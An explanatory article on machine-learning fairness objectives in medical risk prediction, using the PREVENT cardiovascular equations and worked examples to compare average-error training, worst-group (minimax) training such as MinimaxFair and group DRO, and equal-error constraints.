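# Why the right fairness objective in machine learning depends on the application: worst-group error and individual error in medical prediction

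## What is a fairness mitigation, and what does a medical risk model predict?

Researchers in machine learning fairness study how the errors of predictive models fall on different groups of people, and how to change that. In medicine, most of these models are risk models, which use a patient's record to estimate the probability of a medical outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. A risk model may be more accurate for men than for women, or for one ethnic group than for another. A fairness mitigation is a change that developers make to a model's data, training or decision thresholds to make it fairer. What counts as fairer is disputed. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in health models, reports over two dozen proposed definitions, many of which conflict.

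### From patient record to statin

In 2023, the American Heart Association developed a set of risk models called the PREVENT equations. Since March 2026, the main US cholesterol guideline has used one of them, PREVENT-ASCVD, to help doctors decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. ASCVD stands for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which here means a heart attack or stroke, fatal or not.

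The inputs are ordinary entries in a patient's record. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, list them as age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and current treatment with statins or blood pressure drugs. Men and women have separate equations, and race is not an input. A single entry can move the result a long way. For a 50-year-old woman with otherwise average values, Krishnan and colleagues calculated a ten-year risk of 1.4% at a systolic pressure of 90 and 8.2% at a pressure of 200. (Those figures are for total cardiovascular disease, which adds heart failure to ASCVD.)

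Doctors then compare the score with a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which a patient is a candidate for treatment, a test or a referral. Khan and Eaton set out the guideline's bands in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Below 3%, most patients get advice on lifestyle. From 3% to just under 5%, doctor and patient discuss whether to start a statin. From 5%, the guideline recommends starting one, and from 10%, a high-intensity one. The score sets the starting point, but doctors can still adjust for things the equation leaves out, such as family history, or order a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries when the decision is unclear. A man with a score of 4% would discuss statins with his doctor, who would recommend one if the same equation had put him at 5.5%.

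Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a summary of the guideline, supports the 3% threshold by citing randomised trials in which the benefit of statins exceeded their potential harm at event rates of about 3% and above. It adds that PREVENT scores are 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations, so 3% on the new scale covers about as many US adults as 5% did on the old one. A threshold therefore only makes sense together with the model that produces the scores. Changes to the rules around the threshold can matter as much as the ten-year score itself. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), nearly 25 million more US adults qualify for statins than under the previous guideline, and the largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk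 but an elevated thirty-year risk.

### Measuring error

After ten years the patient has either had a heart attack or stroke, or has not. A loss function turns the distance between the score and that outcome into a number. Two are common:

- The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 20% costs (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the patient has a heart attack and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if not.
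- Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The same prediction costs −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if the patient has a heart attack and −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if not.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) class both as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities minimize expected loss.

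Group error is the average loss over the members of one group. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Their model's Brier score ranged from 0.06 to 0.11 across five ethnic groups.

Individual error is a different quantity: the gap between the risk a model gives a patient and that patient's risk given everything recorded about them. Nobody can observe it directly, because a patient has one outcome and not a percentage of one. Its relation to the Brier score is simple, though. If a patient's risk given the record is *r* and the model gives *p*, the expected Brier score is

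*r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)².

The second term is the squared individual error. The first term's average over a group is the group's noise floor, the error that would remain even with the best possible model for the available data. Suppose *r* is 8% and the model predicts 4%. The first term is then 0.0736 and the second is 0.0016. The prediction is half the patient's actual risk, which changes the recommendation from "start a statin" to "discuss it", but this error accounts for only about 2% of his expected loss. Small differences in group error can therefore hide mistakes that matter to patients, and large differences may have little to do with the model's mistakes.

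A risk model is well calibrated when its predictions match observed risk, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 542,848 members of a Californian health system. For ASCVD, the basic version of the equation predicted 1.27 times the observed risk among Asian adults as a whole and 1.50 times among Korean adults. If the ratio for Korean adults held at every level of risk, those with a predicted risk of 4.5% would have an observed risk of 3%. The finding may not carry over to other health systems. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found good calibration for ASCVD across most racial and ethnic groups in a different cohort. The European heart-risk model SCORE2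 has also performed worse for some groups, namely people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin, according to Dutch analyses cited in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025).

A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about individuals. If half of a group has a risk of 2% and the other half 8%, a model that gives everyone 5% is perfectly calibrated for the group, but its estimate for each member is off by three percentage points.

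Once a threshold is set, the true positive rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model puts at or above it, and the false positive rate is the same share among patients without the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, with a threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery. The model put 414 of the 434 women with a malignant tumour above the threshold, a true positive rate of 95%, and 164 of the 460 women with a benign tumour, a false positive rate of 36%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, and the right threshold depends on how bad a needless operation is compared with a missed cancer.

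### Why groups differ in error

A gap in error between groups sometimes means that the developers trained the model badly, but it can have other causes. Chen and colleagues split a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the floor just described. Bias arises when the form of the model is too rigid to fit the group. Variance arises because the developers had one limited sample of patients, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Only bias plainly results from how the developers built the model.

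Variance is larger for groups with less data. According to Au and colleagues, Asian and Pacific Islander participants made up less than 3% of the sample behind PREVENT, compared with about 6% of the US population. More data can substantially reduce differences in error between groups. When Chen and colleagues predicted incomes from census records, the gap between men and women in false negatives shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But they estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Small groups also do not always have the highest error. In the intensive-care study, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%.

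The available features may also be less informative about one group. Gao and colleagues mention that family history, an important predictor of cancer, is less reliably documented for Black participants, and that patients from low-income backgrounds have more measurements missing from their records. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows mathematically that, in linear regression, noisy features are enough to produce different errors in groups whose features are distributed differently, and that neither more patients nor a separate model for each group removes the difference. The remedy, if there is one, is to measure new features or measure the existing ones more accurately.

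Error can also differ between groups because incidence does. In a group where everyone's risk is 5%, a perfect model has a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Where everyone's risk is 10%, a perfect model has a score of 0.09, nearly twice the error. The incidence of heart disease does differ between groups. After adjustment for age and sex, Au and colleagues found 2.19 ASCVD events per 1,000 person-years among Asian adults, 2.74 among White adults and 3.36 among Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander adults. Incidence doesn't explain every difference in error, since Black and Hispanic patients in the intensive-care study died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error. More generally, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines six ways in which the data of two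 groups can differ, and finds that even the best possible model doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of them.

Wrongly recorded outcomes are harder to deal with, because they may not show up in measured error. Gao and colleagues describe a commercial tool for choosing patients for extra care that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Less had been spent on Black patients than on White patients in similar health, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A model could predict costs perfectly in both groups and still be unfair.

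### Three aims, three models

Even with sound outcome data, a team may have to choose between groups. Besides its basic version, PREVENT has a fuller one with optional inputs for blood sugar, a urine test of kidney damage, and neighbourhood deprivation. For total cardiovascular disease, Au and colleagues found that the fuller version moved the ratio of predicted to observed risk from 1.18 to 0.96 among Asian adults, close to the ideal of 1, but from 0.84 to 0.63 among White adults, much further from it. Since neither version is better for everyone, the team needs an aim, and three are common.

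The first is the lowest average error. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the available model with the lowest average loss over all patients. Every patient counts the same, so a group counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 3% of patients, cutting its Brier score by 0.02 improves the overall average by only 0.0006, and an increase of about 0.00062 in the score for the other patients cancels that out.

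A team that instead wants equal error across groups imposes a parity constraint, which requires some measure to be the same for every group. The measure could be the Brier score, the true positive rate ("equal opportunity"), or the true and false positive rates together ("equalised odds"). The choice matters because when incidence differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot in general be calibrated in each group and also have equal true and false positive rates. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups have different noise floors, no team can equalise their error without either new information or extra error on top of the floor. In the worst case, the team closes the gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group without improving them for the worse-off group, which is called levelling down. Some methods reach parity by randomising some predictions, which Chen and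 colleagues call unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

The third aim is to minimize error for the worst-off group. Under this worst-group objective, also called minimax fairness, the team compares the highest group error of each candidate model and chooses the model with the lowest, usually with the help of special training algorithms. Gaps between groups and average error do not matter in themselves. Predictions for other patients can become less accurate, as long as none of their groups ends up with the highest error.

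The following example uses invented Brier scores to show how the three can differ. Group A has 80% of the patients and group B has 20%.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Average | Aim that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.068 | Lowest average error |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.074 | Lowest error for the worst-off group |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | Equal error |

Model 3 is pure levelling down, and there seems to be no reason to choose it. The choice between models 1 and 2 is much less obvious. Group B gains 0.010 per patient under model 2 and group A loses the same amount, but group A has four times as many patients. None of the columns shows how individual patients within a group fare. A separate family of definitions, called individual fairness, addresses that.

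Whichever aim a team adopts, it can intervene before, during or after training, and *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* gives examples of each. Before training, developers can change the data, for instance by giving more weight to patients from under-represented groups or by adding synthetic patients. During training, they can add a penalty for unequal error rates to the quantity the algorithm minimises. After training, they can leave the model unchanged and adjust its decision thresholds. For statins, this could mean using a different cut-off for Korean patients, which would change who gets the drug without changing anyone's score.

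The same article treats the choice of a fairness measure as a policy choice, with different trade-offs in critical-care triage and in screening. Cava Lab's *Fair Machine Learning for Health Care*, a research group's account of its work, similarly suggests that fair priority between patients might matter more in triage, while error rates might matter more when a model predicts how one patient will do under a treatment plan. Different aims lead to different models from the same patient data, so a team has to choose between them, but neither source settles how much the application should determine that choice.

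## How does training for the worst-off group work?

Standard training fits a model once, to the data as they are. Training for the worst-off group usually means fitting it many times, with more and more weight on the groups that have high error. The objective itself is short. Given a set of candidate models and *K* groups of patients, the team looks for

min over models *h* of max over groups *k* of errorₖ(*h*),

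where errorₖ(*h*) is the group error of model *h* for group *k*.

### Where the objective comes from

Researchers reached this objective from two directions. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) wanted image and language models that keep working when the mix of groups changes between training and use. A team that doesn't know the future mix can prepare for the worst one. Average error is highest when the mix contains only the group with the highest error, so preparing for the worst mix means minimising the highest group error. This approach is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

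Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, treat each group's error as a separate quantity to minimise. They start from the Pareto front, the set of models for which no group's error can fall without another group's rising. A model off the front does what they call unnecessary harm, because at least one group's error could be reduced without raising any other's. They choose the model on the front with the lowest worst-group error. They assume that the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, so their method would not have helped with the commercial tool that used healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs.

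Both methods train a single model for everyone. Developers have to know which group each patient in the training data belongs to, but the finished model doesn't need that information. PREVENT doesn't use race as an input, for example, but its developers could in principle still use race labels during training. The alternative is to train a separate model for each group, which is how PREVENT handles sex. Separate models remove the conflict between groups, but they require group membership at prediction time, leave small groups with little data, and don't work for overlapping groups such as "women" and "patients over 65".

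### MinimaxFair, round by round

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for this objective, MinimaxFair, and proves that it converges. The algorithm is a game between two procedures, a learner that picks models and a regulator that sets the group weights.

1. Each group's weight λₖ starts at its share of the patients.
2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, the sum of λₖ · errorₖ(*h*) over all groups.
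3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · errorₖ), where η is a step size. Groups with high error gain weight relative to the others.
4. After *T* rounds of steps 2 and 3, the output is a random mixture: for each prediction, the system draws one of the *T* models with equal probability.

The first round is therefore just standard training. The invented models from before can illustrate the later rounds, again with 80% of patients in group A and 20% in group B. Model 1 had errors of 0.060 for A and 0.100 for B, and model 2 had 0.070 and 0.090. This example replaces model 3 with a model 4, which has errors of 0.100 and 0.080. The step size is 20, much larger than the algorithm would normally use, so that the weights change visibly within a few rounds.

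In round 1, the learner picks model 1, which has the lowest weighted error, 0.8 × 0.060 + 0.2 × 0.100 = 0.068. The regulator then multiplies A's weight by exp(20 × 0.060) ≈ 3.32 and B's by exp(20 × 0.100) ≈ 7.39, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.64 and 0.36. In round 2, the learner picks model 1 again, because its weighted error is 0.074, compared with 0.077 for model 2. By round 3, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55, and the learner switches to model 2, whose weighted error is 0.081, compared with 0.082 for model 1.

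| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Learner's choice | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Model 1 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Model 1 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Model 2 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Model 2 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | Model 2 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Model 4 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.73 | Model 2 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

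In round 6, group A has the higher error for the first time, so the regulator gives some weight back to it. From then on, the learner alternates between models 4 and 2. After 100 rounds it has picked model 1 twice, model 2 fifty times and model 4 forty-eight times. A model drawn at random from these 100 picks has an expected error of 0.0842 for A and 0.0854 for B. The exact optimum is an even mix of models 2 and 4, which has an expected error of 0.085 for both groups. None of the three models does as well alone, since even the best of them, model 2, has an error of 0.090 for B.

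B's weight ends up moving back and forth across 0.75, where models 2 and 4 have the same weighted error. In effect, the team is training as if B made up three quarters of its patients instead of a fifth. More generally, Martinez and colleagues show that when the losses and the set of models are convex, every model on the Pareto front is the result of ordinary training with some set of group weights. The right weights are hard to find, and weighting all groups equally doesn't reliably work. When Sagawa and colleagues tried equal weights on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy in the worst group was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

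### What the algorithm guarantees

For losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that after ln *K* / (2ε²) rounds the mixture's highest group error is within ε of the lowest achievable. The argument is short:

- Exponential weights have the property that, averaged over the rounds, the weighted error falls at most ε short of the average error of whichever group turns out worst.
- In every round, the learner's model has a weighted error no higher than that of the ideal worst-group solution, because the learner picks the lowest.
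- A weighted average of the ideal solution's group errors can't exceed its highest group error.

Put together, the mixture's worst group is at most ε worse off than under the ideal solution.

That means about 3,500 rounds for two groups and about 10,400 for eight when ε = 0.01. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving ε quadruples it, and each round refits the model from scratch. A tolerance of 0.01 is also as large as the difference between models 1 and 2. In practice, the algorithm can get much closer in far fewer rounds. In the example, it came within 0.0004 after 100 rounds.

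The proof assumes that the learner always finds the model that best fits the weighted data. This is realistic for linear regression with squared error and logistic regression with log-loss, but not when error is measured as the share of yes-or-no predictions that are wrong. For that measure, Diana and colleagues describe their algorithm as a principled heuristic.

With the Brier score or log-loss, a team can also avoid the random draw by giving each patient the average of the models' predictions. Both losses are convex, so averaging can't raise any group's expected error above what it would be with the random draw.

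Training for the worst-off group does not guarantee low error for new patients. Diana and colleagues show that the gap between the worst group's error in the training data and its error in the wider population depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. The gap can be larger when that group is small, and the smallest groups are often the ones a team is worried about.

### Group DRO in neural networks

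Refitting a large neural network thousands of times is impractical, so Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm updates the group weights and the model together. At each step, it takes a training example from one group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, and adjusts the model slightly, in proportion to the weight. This adds less than 5% to training time and produces one network instead of a mixture.

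Training for the worst-off group with group DRO may achieve nothing on its own. In one test, networks were trained to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or dark-haired. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but only 41.1% in the worst group, and group DRO also reached 41.1% in the worst group. Both networks had essentially memorised the training photographs, so the gap between groups appeared only on new ones. Because training error was close to zero in every group, group DRO had no worst group to prioritise during training.

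The remedy was to stop the networks from memorising. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group and 93.5% on average, while standard training with the same penalty stayed at 37.8% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding a term *C*/√*n*ₖ to each group's training error, because networks overfit small groups more. Here *n*ₖ is the group's size and *C* is a constant. On a bird-classification task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. A heart-risk equation with a dozen inputs can't memorise its patients, so this problem mostly concerns networks that read scans or clinical notes.

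Noise is a more general problem. Group DRO is now common in training language models, for instance to set the proportions of different kinds of text, and *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that outliers tend to dominate the worst case. One existing fix discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. This would be risky with patient data, because a high loss can come from a wrongly recorded outcome or from a heart attack the model failed to predict.

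### A ceiling on every group's error

The exact worst-group solution is one extreme, and a team may prefer something between it and standard training. Diana and colleagues' second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, minimises average error subject to a ceiling γ:

minimise error(*h*) subject to errorₖ(*h*) ≤ γ for every group *k*.

Here a group's weight is its share of the patients plus an extra weight λₖ, which starts at zero. After each round, the regulator adds η · (errorₖ − γ) to λₖ, but never lets λₖ fall below zero. A group's extra weight therefore grows while its error is above the ceiling γ and shrinks toward zero while its error is below it. If standard training already keeps every group under the ceiling, the extra weights stay at zero and the method is the same as standard training.

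In the example, γ can range from 0.100, B's error under standard training, down to 0.085, the lowest achievable:

| Ceiling γ | Solution | Error for A | Error for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | Model 1 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| 0.095 | Half model 1, half model 2 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| 0.090 | Model 2 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| 0.085 | Half model 2, half model 4 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

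Lowering the ceiling from 0.100 to 0.090 raises average error by 0.006. Lowering it by another 0.005 raises average error by a further 0.011, which is more than three times as much per unit of improvement for B. A team that saw this table might well stop at 0.090, but it wouldn't have the table if it ran only the exact version.

The ceiling can also apply to false positive or false negative rates. The exact objective is useless for these rates, because a model that never flags anyone has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues tried the relaxed version on the COMPAS data, which cover people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Forcing that rate to zero raised overall error to 0.44, while a ceiling of 0.05 gave an overall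 error of 0.39.

The relaxed version has a much weaker guarantee. For two groups and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 270,000 rounds, compared with 35 for MinimaxFair. Faster methods exist for special cases such as linear regression with squared error. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) gives algorithms for this case that move smoothly between minimizing average error and minimizing worst-group error.

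With three or more groups, many models can share the lowest worst-group error but have very different errors on the remaining groups. A ceiling also helps to break these ties, because setting γ to that lowest value selects the tied model with the lowest average error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes minimising the second-highest group error instead, then the third-highest, and so on. The paper also shows that, with this method, even a tiny overestimate of the lowest worst-group error can raise the error of a group later in the order from 0 to 0.25.

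### Why it is never worse than equal error

The worst-group solution minimizes the highest group error over the available models. Suppose one of those models gives every group the same error *g*. The worst-group solution's highest error is then at most *g*, so no group has a higher error under it than under the equal-error model.

Martinez and colleagues add that a team that must have equal errors across groups can start from the worst-group solution and raise the better-off groups' errors until all groups match. The result is at least as good for every group as any other equal-error model. Sometimes the worst-group solution already has equal errors, as with the even mix of models 2 and 4 in the example.

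This result applies only when the parity constraint requires exact equality of the same error measure that the team minimises. Standard training, or a parity constraint that tolerates a small gap, can leave some group better off than the worst-group solution does.

Diana and colleagues compared minimizing the worst group's error with equalizing error across groups on real data. When they predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalizing error raised the error for autumn and winter to that of the worst season and changed nothing else, as the theory suggests. The difference was larger on the COMPAS data, with groups by race and by sex. Under the worst-group solution, the highest group error was about 0.325, and some groups had errors as low as 0.295. Under equal error, every group's error was between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the worst-off group's error was about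 six percentage points higher.

The requirement of equal error does not by itself explain all of that loss. Raising the error of the better-off groups to match the worst-off group would in principle have given every group an error of about 0.325. The rest presumably comes from the equal-error algorithm and the simple type of classifier that Diana and colleagues used for both objectives. The theory shows that equal error can't do better for any group than training for the worst-off group does, but the six-point difference was measured on training data, for one dataset and one algorithm.

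### Choosing other points on the Pareto front

Lowest average error and lowest worst-group error are only two ways of picking a model from the front, and recent work has added others. One reason to want them is that raw error is hard to compare between groups with different noise floors. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, therefore measure how much of the possible improvement each group gets:

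(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest error achievable for the group),

where the baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone. They then maximise this fraction for the group where it is lowest. In census data from North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for those of white workers. A method that minimised the largest shortfall from each group's best possible error captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. Under the new criterion both groups got 57%. Han and colleagues don't claim that their criterion is right everywhere.

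*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) looks at decisions instead of prediction errors. It trades off the decision maker's goals against a fairness score, which can be the welfare of the worst-off group. It proves that the best rules apply a separate threshold to each group's predicted probabilities. For some fairness scores, though, the best rule favours people below a threshold. In a hospital, that could mean treating lower-risk patients ahead of higher-risk patients from the same group.

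The most general of these proposals is BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarisation), from Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*. It solves two nested problems: the inner one trains a model with given group weights, which keeps it on the Pareto front, and the outer one adjusts those weights to improve whichever fairness measure the team chooses. If the measure is the highest group error, BADR has the same aim as MinimaxFair. The more common approach, adding a penalty for unfairness to standard training, can push a model off the front, as Tanji and colleagues show in three tests on employment data.

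They also ran BADR on 102 datasets from the US census, with men and women as the groups and a version of individual fairness as the measure. On new data, its average unfairness score was 0.295, compared with 0.337 for the worst-group objective, and accuracy was about 76.3% for both. BADR had an advantage because it optimised the measure used in the comparison, but the improvement did carry over to data it had not trained on. In a second test, on regression tasks, the measure was demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, a model could satisfy this only by overstating one group's risk or understating another's. BADR optimises whatever measure it is given, so a team still has to decide whether that measure suits the application.

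## When does helping the worst-off group raise error for other patients?

Helping the worst-off group raises error for other patients when patients with identical records have different risks depending on their group and the model can't tell the groups apart. The model then gives these patients the same prediction, and moving that prediction toward one group's risk moves it away from the other's.

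### One prediction for two groups

Suppose group A has 90% of the patients and a true risk of 10%, while group B has 10% of the patients and a true risk of 30%. The model has no inputs, so it must give everyone the same risk *h*. The expected Brier scores are

- 0.09 + (*h* − 0.1)² for group A
- 0.21 + (*h* − 0.3)² for group B

The constants 0.09 and 0.21 are the noise floors. The squared terms are what the choice of *h* adds.

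| Aim | Predicted risk | Error for A | Error for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error (standard training) | 12% | 0.0904 | 0.2424 | 0.1056 |
| Equal excess over the noise floor | 20% | 0.1000 | 0.2200 | 0.1120 |
| Lowest error for the worst-off group | 30% | 0.1300 | 0.2100 | 0.1380 |
| Equal error | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Standard training with group as an input | 10% for A, 30% for B | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.1020 |

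Standard training predicts the overall incidence for every patient, which is nearly right for A and far too low for B. The worst-group objective predicts B's risk for everyone, which is three times A's risk. Per patient, B's error falls by 0.0324 and A's rises by 0.0396. Since A has nine times as many patients, the total increase in A's error is eleven times the total decrease in B's.

Group A has no influence on the worst-group solution, so the team would get the same model if it deleted A's records. A's error is lower than B's for every prediction under 50%, and an algorithm such as MinimaxFair therefore keeps moving weight to B until A has practically none.

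This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *a* and *b* be the risks in groups A and B, with *b* higher. If the model predicts *b* for everyone, B's error exceeds A's by (*b* − *a*)(1 − 2*b*), which is positive whenever *b* is below 50%. B then has the higher error even with the prediction that is best for it, so no other prediction can lower the highest error. For any outcome with a risk below 50% in both groups, a model without inputs that minimizes the highest group error will therefore predict the higher-risk group's risk for everyone.

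*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives a similar condition for linear regression. The condition holds when the gap between the groups' noise floors is larger than the extra error that the less noisy group has under the noisier group's best model. The noisier group then has the higher error even under that model, so the worst-group objective gives it all the weight. In the example, the gap is 0.12 and the extra error is 0.04.

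Equalising the errors leaves both groups worse off than standard training does. The team has to raise the prediction to 50%, above the true risk of both groups, to make A's error as large as B's. This is well outside the Pareto front, which runs from *h* = 10% to *h* = 30%. The same thing can happen with real models. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* describes a known concern that penalties for unequal performance often fail to improve the model for any group and can make it fit worse for all of them.

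A prediction of 20% is a compromise that gives B 69% of the reduction in error it would get at 30%, with 24% of the increase in A's error. Because errors are squared, a small change in the prediction has little effect on A's error near A's risk, or on B's error near B's risk.

If the model has group membership as an input, there is no tradeoff between the two groups' errors. Standard training predicts each group's own risk, which minimizes both errors. Whether a model may use group membership depends on the application. B's error is still more than twice A's, and no training method can lower it with these data, but better measurements might. For example, if B were an equal mix of patients at 10% and 50% risk, a test that told them apart would lower B's minimum error from 0.21 to 0.17.

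### Where the conflict comes from

Martinez and colleagues prove that the same split holds when the model has inputs: a group's error is its noise floor plus the average squared gap between its members' risks and the model's predictions. They also derive the best prediction *h*(*x*) for a patient with record *x* under any set of group weights λₖ, given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model:

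*h*(*x*) = Σ λₖ *p*ₖ(*x*) *r*ₖ(*x*) / Σ λₖ *p*ₖ(*x*),

where *r*ₖ(*x*) is the risk of a patient in group *k* with that record, and *p*ₖ(*x*) is how common the record is in group *k*. The prediction is an average of the groups' risks. A group counts for more if it has a larger weight, or if the record is more common among its members.

The group weights make no difference in two cases. If patients with the same record have the same risk whatever their group, the average equals that risk under any weights. If the record identifies the patient's group, only that group contributes to the average. In both cases a single model reaches every group's noise floor at once, though errors can still be unequal because the floors can differ.

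When a patient's record almost reveals their group, standard training can bring both groups' errors close to the floor, while the exact worst-group objective can still raise one group's error considerably to lower the other's slightly. If the example includes one more input, a marker carried by 99% of B and 1% of A, standard training predicts about 28% for patients with the marker and 10% for those without it. The errors are 0.0903 for A and 0.2107 for B, both close to the floor. The worst-group objective still predicts 30% for everyone, because 1% of B lacks the marker and any lower prediction for patients without it would raise B's error slightly. Compared with standard training, this lowers B's error by 0.0007 and raises A's by 0.0397. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair, which caps each group's error, would keep the standard model if the cap were 0.211.

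### When standard training already does the job

If helping the worst-off group doesn't raise error for other patients, training specifically for that group should be unnecessary. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove this in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* under two conditions. Group membership must be recoverable from the features, and the set of available models must be expressive enough to include any combination that uses one of its models for one group and another for everyone else.

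The proof is by contradiction. Suppose standard training produced a model that was not the best available for some group. The team could then build a combined model that used the group's best model for its members and the original model for all other patients. This combined model would have a lower average error, and by the second condition it is among the available models. But standard training picks the available model with the lowest average error, which is a contradiction. The standard model is therefore the best available for every group, including the worst-off one.

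A worst-group solution can be much worse than the standard model for some groups. In the example with group as an input, B's error can't fall below 0.21, so A's error can rise to 0.21, at a predicted risk of about 45%, without changing the objective. Martinez and colleagues rule out this unnecessary error by requiring a model on the Pareto front.

Singh and colleagues also cover groups that are only partly recoverable. If a rule can pick out, say, 60% of a group without including anyone else, standard training does as well as the group's own best model on at least 60% of the group's members. They also prove that standard training is enough, without any information about groups, if patients with the same record have the same risk and the model can represent that risk.

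They then trained five kinds of model on 36 datasets, with group as an input in each. Twenty-four of the datasets came from US census surveys and only four from patient records. For all five kinds of model, they could rule out that MinimaxFair was more accurate than standard training for the worst-off group by an average of one percentage point or more on new data. MinimaxFair often did worse than standard training for neural networks, possibly because it isn't guaranteed to converge for them.

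The results were weaker for simple models. Using log-loss and a margin of 0.01, Singh and colleagues could not rule out a disadvantage for logistic regression or for decision trees with eight levels. Using accuracy, they could rule one out on the training data for trees with four or eight levels but not for trees with two. The failures to rule out a disadvantage fit the theory, although they don't show that one exists. If a team adds group membership to a logistic regression, the model can shift a whole group's risk up or down, but blood pressure still has the same coefficient in both groups. Many clinical risk equations are about this simple, so a team can't assume that the second condition holds for them.

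### What changes with limited data

The theorem concerns error on the training data and does not account for the uncertainty of small samples. A model that treats B separately has to estimate B's risk from B's patients alone. In the example, the risks of 10% and 30% are so far apart that this separate estimate is more accurate, on average, than the pooled one from about seven B patients onward. If B's risk were 12% instead of 30%, it would take about 300 patients. With fewer than that, treating B separately would make predictions for B worse on average.

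Fallah and colleagues study how limited data affect a single linear model that serves two groups. The choice of group weights sets a target point on the Pareto front, but a model fitted to limited data misses it. They show that this miss can move error from one group to the other while barely changing the weighted average of the two groups' errors. The weighted average is at its minimum at the target point, so small deviations have little effect on it. Neither group's own error is at its minimum there, so the same deviations can change each group's error more.

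In the original example, with 1,000 patients, the standard error of the overall incidence is about one percentage point. If the team estimates 13% instead of 12%, average error rises by only 0.0001. Error rises by 0.0005 for A and falls by 0.0035 for B, 35 times the change in the average. An estimate of 11% would have raised B's error by a similar amount. A team that monitored only average error would miss both of these changes in B's error.

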